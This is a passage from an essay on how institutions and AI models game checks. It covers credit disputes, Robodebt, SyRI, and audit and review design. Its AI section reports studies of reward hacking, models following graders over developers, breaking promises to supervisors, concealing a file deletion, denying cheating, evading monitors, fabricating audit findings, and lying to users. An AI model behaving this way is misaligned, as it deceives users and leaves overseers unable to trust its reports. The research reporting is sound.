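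The ruling should help people who suspect their data is wrong, since they can check what the company used against the facts. It helps less when the decision rule itself is bad, because a company that describes how different data would have changed the result can still choose which differences to mention. In Freiesleben and colleagues' own interpretation, the GDPR arguably entitles people to more, including a chance to try alternative data on the model.

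The EU AI Act's *Article 86* adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation makes using a high-risk AI system, if they significantly affect people in a way those people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't entitle anyone to a different decision. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the postponement of the high-risk rules also covers the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

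### How credit-report disputes became a routine

American law on credit reports requires an investigation, not only an explanation. Three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records of people's debts from lenders and sell reports to other lenders, landlords and employers. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bureau that receives a dispute must carry out a reasonable reinvestigation, normally within 30 days. It must correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify.

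The credit bureaus turned this duty into an exchange of codes. A consumer might send a two-page letter with bank statements. The bureau would reduce it to a short code meaning something like "not mine" or "disputes amount", sometimes with a line of text, and send that to the lender that had supplied the record. The lender would compare the record with its own files and reply that it was correct. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, reported that the credit bureaus passed about 85% of disputes to data suppliers and generally didn't forward consumers' documents. They started doing so the following year.

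Comparing a disputed credit record with the lender's files can reveal a mistake only if the lender's files don't contain the same mistake. Suppose 100 people dispute records that are wrong. In 40 cases the bureau garbled what the lender sent, and in the other 60 the lender's own files are wrong. After the comparison, the bureau corrects the 40 records it garbled but confirms the other 60 as accurate. All 100 people get an answer within 30 days, so an inspector who counts answers will find full compliance.

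Still, disputes correct many mistakes. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, about 1,000 people checked their credit reports with expert help. Roughly a quarter found an error that might matter, and about four in five of those who filed a dispute got at least one change. In 2015 the commission followed up 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded, and about 70% still believed their reports were wrong. Some of them may have been mistaken, but people without expert help might do worse than these participants.

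The National Consumer Law Center's *Experian Accused of Improperly Investigating Disputes, Threatening Consumers’ Access to Credit* quotes one of its attorneys, Chi Chi Wu, as saying that the bureaus have conducted "perfunctory" investigations for decades. Wu wrote critical reports on the dispute system in 2009 and 2019. These are an advocate's views, not repeated measurements. If they are right, the investigations were weak for a long time, rather than good at first and gradually worse. Cost probably encourages perfunctory investigations, since Stewart estimates that there are about 8 million disputes a year and that each costs only $5 to $10 to handle.

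In January 2025 the CFPB sued Experian for what it called "sham investigations". It alleged that Experian didn't properly investigate disputes and sometimes put errors back on reports after removing them. If so, a successful challenge didn't always permanently correct even the disputed record. In May a judge found that the agency had sufficiently alleged that Experian failed to send complete records of disputes to the suppliers of the data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025). The court dismissed the complaint in August but allowed the agency to amend it, and let the new version proceed in October. The CFPB's case summary, *Experian Information Solutions Inc*, lists the two sides as still gathering evidence after a ruling in January 2026, so the allegations remain unproven.

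The CFPB has dropped six other enforcement actions over credit reporting, according to the law firm Goodwin's review *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). Consumers can also sue. Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026) describes a woman whose report showed a growing debt even after her card company had credited the late fees and interest back to her. A federal court has let her pursue a claim that three bureaus failed to reinvestigate reasonably.

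Consumers can also misuse a complaints procedure. Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than double the 3.2 million it received in 2024. The agency blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers. If many complaints are mass-produced, companies have a better excuse for giving all of them routine answers, which harms people who are reporting real errors.

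In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Outsiders will find it harder to notice when many people describe the same fault. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports a settlement over one such shared fault, a coding error that gave lenders inaccurate scores for three weeks in 2022. Consumers sued as a group, which made the error worth pursuing even where each person's loss was small.

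### Why an operator settles the cases it may lose

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter explained how an organisation can lose individual disputes without having to change its rules. He distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and government agencies, which deal with the same kind of case repeatedly, from "one-shotters", who go to court once. One-shotters mostly care about the result, while repeat players also care about the precedent because it will affect their later cases. Repeat players can therefore settle the cases they may lose and pursue the ones likely to produce a favourable precedent.

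Suppose an agency has used the same doubtful method to claim $2,000 from each of 10,000 people, and one of them sues. Cancelling that debt costs the agency $2,000, but a ruling against the method would cost $20 million. Leaving aside legal fees and the value of a victory, cancelling makes financial sense if the agency thinks its chance of losing is more than one in 10,000. The person suing will probably accept, since certain relief now is better than possible relief in two years. The other 9,999 people then get no ruling on the method from that case, and may never hear about it.

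Galanter called these ideas "speculations" and didn't measure how often organisations behave this way. The strategy also depends on settlements not becoming widely known. If the other 9,999 learned that the agency gives in to anyone who sues, many of them would sue too.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of Galanter's argument because a public inquiry later examined what officials had known about its legality. The Department of Human Services tried out the scheme in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme compared the earnings people had reported with yearly figures from the tax office. It asked them to explain any difference, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply details such as payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure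 evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and correctly reports no earnings during 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. In a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software would calculate that the person should have received only A$100 a fortnight and owes A$5,850, when the person owes nothing.

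In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average could not establish such a debt, and that the department had to prove the debt rather than leave the person to disprove it. Carney decided further cases the same way that year, and other tribunal members reached similar conclusions.

These decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the scheme continued for more than two years. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions on benefits, and they didn't bind the department in other cases. The department could have appealed against Carney's decisions, but it didn't. An appeal would have gone to a higher level of the tribunal, which generally published its reasons. Early in 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged the method in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service. The department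 reduced her debt to zero before the court could rule on the method.

In its 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind didn't fit the law. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in an opinion that officials left in draft. The commission recommended that departments set up a system to identify tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions, and that the tribunal publish them.

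The department's conduct fits Galanter's prediction about cases an organisation may lose. It cancelled the debt in a case that could have set a damaging precedent, and accepting an unpublished defeat has much the same effect as settling. There is less evidence for the other half of his argument, since the department doesn't seem to have looked for a favourable case to fight. Disorganisation may also explain part of the record, because officials can ignore tribunal decisions unintentionally if nobody is responsible for reading them. But officials who had seen the legal advice had good reason to expect a loss.

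### Two challenges that ended a system

Victoria Legal Aid also brought a case in 2019 for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the department had taken to pay a supposed debt. The department again gave up the debt and returned the money. But Amato also claimed interest, which raised the question of whether the department had been entitled to take the refund. While the case was pending, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging was unlawful. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and agreed to a court order that declared Amato's debt invalid.

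The order covered one debt, but its reasoning applied to every debt that rested only on an average. In 2020 the government announced refunds of about A$721 million to 373,000 people, including many who had never appealed.

The Dutch challenge concerned a whole system rather than an individual decision. System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined data from several public bodies to pick out people whom investigators might check for benefit or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued the state over the legislation behind it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was too hard to understand and check to justify such an intrusion. The state didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

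The claimants won without seeing SyRI's risk model. The state had kept it secret, arguing that people might otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection, and the court counted this secrecy against the state. Stewart's finding about evidence may therefore apply mainly to challenges to individual decisions. A challenger who attacks the rule itself may be able to use the operator's secrecy as an argument. Amato's lawyers didn't need the software's source code either, because they already knew that the department was averaging annual income.

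In both cases, the same legal answer applied to everyone the system affected. The backers, a legal aid service and a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a ruling as well as relief for one person. They were repeat players, so neither government faced only one-shotters. The courts' decisions were public and bound the governments.

*Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (Hicks, 2022) uses an example from internet security to argue that authority matters as much as evidence. Anyone can inspect public logs of the certificates that authenticate websites, but in practice only the makers of web browsers can punish a company that issues bad certificates. Carney likewise had enough evidence to see what was wrong with averaging, but could set aside only the debts that came before the tribunal.

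Two successful cases can't show how often such challenges work, and both were against governments. A private insurer might be able to settle with every claimant who got this far. The rulings also don't prevent a government from building a similar system. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on data-sharing between public bodies and private companies.

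## AI models trained against their own checks

When developers train an AI model, it can learn to get round a check even if nobody was looking for a way to do so. By contrast, officials designed Robodebt, and somebody at an insurer would have to think of calling a cut-off a "planning date".

Developers train many chatbots and coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. The score is a proxy for what the developers want.

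Suppose developers are training a model to write a program that sorts invoices, and the grader runs each program on ten test files. An honest attempt passes all ten tests 60% of the time. A program that recognises the ten files and prints the expected answers always passes, though it can't sort any other invoice. Once the model has produced a few programs that cheat this way, training will make them more common.

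Reward hacking means scoring well through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward-seeking, where a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A well-known game-playing program hacked its reward by steering a boat in circles, but it had no concept of a grader. Conversely, a model that refrained from cheating only because it expected a grader to catch it would be seeking reward without hacking it. Such a model may cheat once it no longer expects a grader to check.

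### The human simulator

A grader can judge only what it can observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explores this problem with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out a series of actions whose video they like.

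Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's internal calculations must reflect the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the picture correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple scenes where people know the answer.

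Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. People judge the simple scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and approval alone can't distinguish them. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and then the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

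Human labelling mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 training scenes and get 20 wrong, a perfect direct translator matches 980 of the labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000.

An insurer could use software to tell clinicians whether a patient has help at home. If a patient's old enrolment form lists a spouse who has since died, the software might be able to infer the death from other records. But if the people who labelled the training cases relied on enrolment forms, the software would score best by repeating the information on the form.

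The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposed remedy of favouring reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. In the centre's counterexample, a reporter uses that state as a source of randomness to choose among situations that fit the video. Its answers vary with the state, as required, but don't reveal whether anyone tampered with the camera.

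Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, and they don't claim to know which reporter training would produce. They show that a high score doesn't prove honesty. Experiments are needed to find out how often models learn to predict the grader.

### Better scores and worse answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as a model is optimised harder against an imperfect grader. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they treated a large model's ratings as the true scores and trained smaller graders to predict them. When they optimised a language model's answers against the smaller graders, the scores from those graders kept rising, while the true scores rose and then fell.

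They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of a statistical measure of how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. When they generated several answers and kept the one the grader scored highest, the true score approximately followed

d(α − βd),

where α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β reflects how quickly the grader's errors erode it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. It returns to its starting level when d is 4, or the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger graders, and graders trained on more data, generally led to better true scores.

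The grader stayed the same along each curve while optimisation increased, so these experiments provide the before-and-after comparison that is mostly missing for insurers and employers. They show that an unchanged check can become less useful as optimisation against it increases. But the models were small by current standards and the "truth" was itself a model, so the curves can't predict when a particular modern grader will start to fail.

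### Models that follow the grader

It is hard to tell whether a model is following its grader or its developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then write code in the style their grader rewards, the model is probably following the grader.

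The documents had to describe both sides' preferences, because in early trials that described only one side's, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but was less successful with the model trained to please users.

They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Results changed less during training when the documents set two of the others against each other. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

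Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, the latest version broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. The earliest version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

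The 87% was close to the latest version's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to break promises. They did change how often it kept its promises, and it mostly kept them when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An inspector who saw only the 9% would have thought the model trustworthy.

The o3 result came from intermediate versions of one model and may not apply to all reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that training does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

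Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose developers divide 10,000 training attempts equally among ten tasks. A shortcut that works on only one task can earn reward in 1,000 attempts, but if there are 1,000 tasks, it can earn reward in only ten. Working out what the grader checks may help in all 10,000 attempts, however many tasks there are.

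Varied training is a standard way to stop models from relying on narrow shortcuts. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that it may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that predicts its graders well can score as highly as one that does what its developers intend.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each of 20 models a cheating rate, which is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

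Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent met the stated requirement to free up space, much as an insurer that sends a stock refusal letter meets a requirement to give a reason.

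Højmark and colleagues mention that METR, an independent evaluator, had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model in its tests. The later GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The two sets of tests differ, so these results don't measure an improvement, but they suggest that developers can reduce cheating even as models improve.

A low rate could also mean that a model has become better at recognising tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models, including GPT-5.5, that faced a choice between a grader and users, identified it as a test, and sided with the users for that reason. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise the style of a test.

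Britain's AI Security Institute also measured cheating, which it defined as leaving a task's permitted scope or breaking its rules. It used an AI monitor to search records of the models' reasoning and actions. The monitor could miss cases, so the institute treats its rates as minimums. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking a model about its own conduct is therefore a weak check.

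Models can also exploit ambiguities in ordinary instructions. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. For instance, a model with a reason to keep its files might hand over just one when asked for "some" of them. Several of the stronger models used such ambiguities to serve their assigned goal, and these models reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict. Because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, the experiments show that models can find loopholes, but not how often they would look for them unprompted.

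Once one agent finds a way to cheat, others may copy it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Agents can evidently learn of a cheat from its rejection, much as an insurer could learn of a loophole by reading about a competitor's fine.

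### When developers penalise what they catch

Developers who notice a model cheating can add a monitor to training and take away reward whenever it flags an attempt. Hu, Ward and colleagues warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore miss most of the cheating later.

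Suppose a monitor catches 90% of crude cheats and 10% of subtle ones. At first, a model produces 95 crude cheats and five subtle ones per 1,000 attempts, and the monitor catches about 86 of the 100. After training that penalises detected cheats, the model produces five crude cheats and 45 subtle ones, and the monitor catches nine. Detected cheating has fallen by about 90%, but actual cheating has only halved. The unchanged monitor now catches 18% of cheats, down from 86%.

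In this example the penalty still reduces cheating, but the developers can no longer use the number of flagged attempts to judge how much cheating remains. The insurer in the appeals example had the same problem when it approved only the requests it expected people to appeal.

An AI auditor can also learn to game its score. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an AI model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning the findings were or by whether the auditor had identified a behaviour the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

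Rosu and Wang got better results by comparing pairs of investigations, though they also had to include models without any planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare. With both changes, the trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for a larger model without this training. The initial failure therefore came from how they had scored the auditor. They could correct it because they knew which behaviours they had planted, whereas a regulator rarely knows in advance which of an insurer's refusals are wrongful.

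### Learning which users to exploit

The nearest laboratory parallel to an insurer that singles out quiet patients is a chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who were exploitable. Among 1,000 users, a chatbot that always gives sensible advice wins approval from 980, while one that always encourages harmful behaviour wins it from the other 20. A chatbot that adapts to each user can win approval from all 1,000, so training favours using any clue that tells the two groups apart.

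In the full study, the chatbot discussed personal problems, booked tickets, advised users who were unsure whether to do something risky, and answered political questions. Training began with a model that already behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. In each round, Williams and colleagues collected new conversations and trained the model towards those that users rated best and away from those they rated worst. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

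In the booking conversations, the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot reported the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York. When users asked about risky activities, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it came to agree with even extreme views.

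Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed conventional safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the conversations about personal problems, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot discouraged users from booking instead, which was harder to detect. This is another example of the nearest-unblocked-strategy pattern.

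The chatbot's stated reasons were no better a safeguard. When Williams and colleagues had it write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. They call this motivated reasoning and note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A reviewer reading these reasons might find them considerate, even though training had rewarded only approval.

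Williams and colleagues also saw similar harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the original chatbot. For evidence from real people, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who judged their answers to factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism but doesn't replicate the targeting of a vulnerable minority.

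Targeting also requires information about the person giving the feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. With users, it can draw on what they write and on stored details about them. An insurer similarly has the patient's record when it decides each claim.

### How far the comparison with institutions goes

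An insurer under a review rule and a model in training can both change how they pass a check faster than the check itself changes, and both benefit from predicting how the checker will respond. Penalizing a model for detected cheating has much the same weakness as penalizing an insurer for lost appeals, because it discourages only conduct that someone is likely to catch. These problems arise whether people or a training algorithm search for ways to pass the check.

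A model in training can try ways around a check faster than an institution can, because developers can have it attempt the same task thousands of times, but an insurer can't try thousands of appeal procedures on the same patients. Training experiments are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an institution's safeguards will weaken, even if the mechanism is the same.

Law and reputation can restrain an insurer even when a check is weak, because a court or a newspaper may examine conduct that the check didn't cover. Neither affects a model during training unless the developers build something similar into the reward. The developers do have a reputation to protect, and published cheating rates may give them a commercial reason to reduce cheating.

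Managers may also decide not to use a loophole because they care about patients, and investigators can ask them what they intended. But training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether or not anyone wanted it. The chatbot that targeted exploitable users therefore can't show that insurers want to target quiet patients.

Developers can also train the same model under two different checks, compare the results and discard the worse version, whereas a regulator can't rerun an insurer's last five years under another rule. But if the insurer trained its own software to reduce appeals, the software's behaviour would change as quickly as it does in any other training, its decisions would affect real patients, and a regulator would see only those decisions.

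## Designs that make safeguards harder to work around

An insurer that can predict which patients will appeal loses little by wrongly refusing everyone else's claims. A regulator could have refusals checked whether or not the patient appeals, stop the insurer from choosing the checker, keep the insurer from knowing in advance what will be checked, or replace a precise test with a broad duty. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and the insurer will probably respond.

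### Reviewing refusals that nobody challenged

Suppose an outside body draws refusals at random and reviews each one as if the patient had appealed. Without this, a wrongful refusal of a patient who never appeals earns the insurer the full saving G. With it, there is a probability r that somebody examines the case anyway, and the refusal stops paying once r exceeds

G / (w·(G + F) + c).

Here w is the chance that the reviewer recognises the refusal as wrongful, F is the penalty for a reversal and c is the insurer's cost of handling the review. Suppose G is $10,000, w is 0.95 and c is $500. To reduce the gain to zero, reviewers would have to examine 68% of refusals if the penalty were $5,000, about 10.5% if it were $90,000, and every refusal if there were no penalty.

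Above the threshold, the insurer loses money on a wrongful refusal even if the patient is certain not to appeal, and loses more if the patient might. It therefore can't profit from predicting which patients will appeal. Below the threshold, the forecast is still valuable. For example, with a $5,000 penalty and reviews of 30% of refusals, the insurer still gains about $5,600 from each wrongful refusal of a patient who won't appeal.

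For an insurer that refuses 10,000 requests a year, the two rates mean 6,800 reviews with the smaller penalty or 1,050 with the larger one. But courts may object to a fine of nine times the price of the care, especially since reviewers will sometimes reverse a sound refusal by mistake.

The calculation also assumes very good reviewers. The review rate has to rise quickly if they miss more:

| Wrongful refusals that reviewers recognise | Review rate needed, $5,000 penalty | Review rate needed, $90,000 penalty |
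|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 10.5% |
| 50% | No rate is enough | 20% |
| 20% | No rate is enough | 49% |

Reviewers may also miss more wrongful refusals when patients don't answer their questions. Suppose they recognise 95% when the patient answers, but only half when the patient doesn't. With a $90,000 penalty and a review rate of 10.5%, wrongly refusing a patient who won't answer still earns the insurer about $4,700. The insurer would then have a financial incentive to predict which patients will answer a reviewer's call.

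### Random review of unemployment claims

American states already review denials of unemployment benefits this way, under federal supervision. Since August 2001 they have drawn random samples of denied claims, including those that nobody appealed. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 cases for each of three types of denial, which concern the worker's past earnings, the reason for leaving the job, and other conditions such as looking for work. Investigators reread the file and gather information from workers, employers and third parties. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) set the timetable for completing the 2025 samples.

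*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, reports that between 11% and 13% of denials of each type were improper in 2023. Appeals could not have produced that figure. In California, a state study found that half of appealed decisions were reversed, while in the state's 2023 samples between 23% and 36% of denials were improper, depending on the type.

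The new fact-finding revealed errors that an auditor would have missed by checking only whether staff had completed the required steps. In 45% of the improper denials over earnings, staff had followed the normal procedure and could not have detected the error that way. The figure was 21% for improper denials over leaving a job and 38% for all other improper denials.

However, although investigators completed reviews of about 98% of the sampled denials in 2024, they did not interview the worker in 41% to 56% of them, depending on the type of denial. They also examined only the issue that had led to the denial. When O'Rourke's 2023 figures are weighted by the number of denials of each type, they show that states paid the worker in about half of the improper cases. In about a sixth, state rules barred a correction, and in the rest the worker had not claimed benefits for those weeks or was ineligible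 for another reason.

The programme is designed to measure errors, and its samples are far too small to deter them. In 2023 it covered about 22,900 of 6.1 million denials, or fewer than four in 1,000. At that rate, the penalty would have to be about $2.8 million to deter wrongly refusing $10,000 of care. National rates have mostly stayed between 10% and 15% since 2011, so measurement alone doesn't seem to have brought a lasting improvement either.

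But the samples repeat the same check over many years, which most safeguards lack. In New Mexico, the share of denials over earnings that were improper fell from 53% in 2019 to 16% in 2023. In Massachusetts, the share of denials over leaving a job that were improper rose from 14% to 26% in a single year. Each figure is based on only about 150 cases, so small changes mean little, but these changes are large.

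An insurer facing random review would probably try to keep cases out of the sampling pool. The unemployment samples exclude denied claims that the worker has withdrawn, which is reasonable for a public agency with little to gain from withdrawals. An insurer could encourage patients to withdraw, or persuade nursing homes not to submit requests it was likely to refuse. The pool would have to include withdrawn requests and any other decision that ends or prevents payment.

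### Checkers that the operator does not choose

Reviewers who depend on the insurer for work may hesitate to reverse its decisions. A similar problem arose in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court in 1996 ordered heavily polluting factories to submit yearly reports from certified auditors. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years running and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports, but the factories still chose and paid their auditors.

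In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test different audit rules. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile factory should have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the readings. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. When independent engineers took readings at some of these factories, 59% were over the limit.

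The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

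False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 of a standard deviation on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave moderately dirty factories little reason to fear an accurate report. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

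Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit, tentatively, at $7,300. They could not tell which of the four changes mattered most, and they warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so auditors had probably still been understating it in the first year despite the repeat visits.

A regulator could apply the same design to health insurance by assigning clinicians to insurers at random, paying them from a central fund and having a second clinician re-examine a fifth of their cases. But clinical judgments are harder to check than chimney readings, which should be similar whichever engineer takes them. Two careful doctors may disagree about whether a patient needs three more weeks of care, and if their pay depended on agreement, they might try to guess each other's answer instead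 of assessing the patient. The second clinician would also have to examine the patient before discharge.

But choosing cases at random can make inspections less effective. In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat factories and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. In their simulations, inspections of factories chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

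Gujarat's regulator could target its inspections because it had some idea, though a poor one, of which factories were dirtiest. A health regulator's main clue is the appeal record. If it sent reviewers wherever appeals were common, they would mostly help patients who already had somebody appealing for them. It would do better to review some cases at random and use the results to decide where to send the remaining reviewers.

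### Keeping the test secret

An operator that knows exactly what an inspector will check can prepare for that and neglect everything else. To prevent this in civil service exams, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1830 keeping candidates from knowing which part of the syllabus the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood proposed something similar for English hospitals in 2004.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when it helps to keep people uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer announces a fixed rate of pay for results on each task, it cannot get both kinds of worker to work on both tasks, and offering a choice of pay schemes doesn't solve the problem. The employer can instead announce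 two schemes, each favouring a different task, and toss a coin after the worker has finished to decide which applies. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks.

An extreme example shows why the insurer's attitude to risk matters. Suppose it has 100 staff hours a week to divide between writing clear refusal letters and phoning nursing homes. The regulator tosses a coin to choose which task to test, then fines the insurer $1,000 for every hour short of 100 that it spent on that task. If the insurer spends all its hours on letters, it will pay either nothing or $100,000, an average of $50,000. If it divides its hours equally, it will certainly pay $50,000. Only an insurer that dislikes risk has a reason to prefer the equal split.

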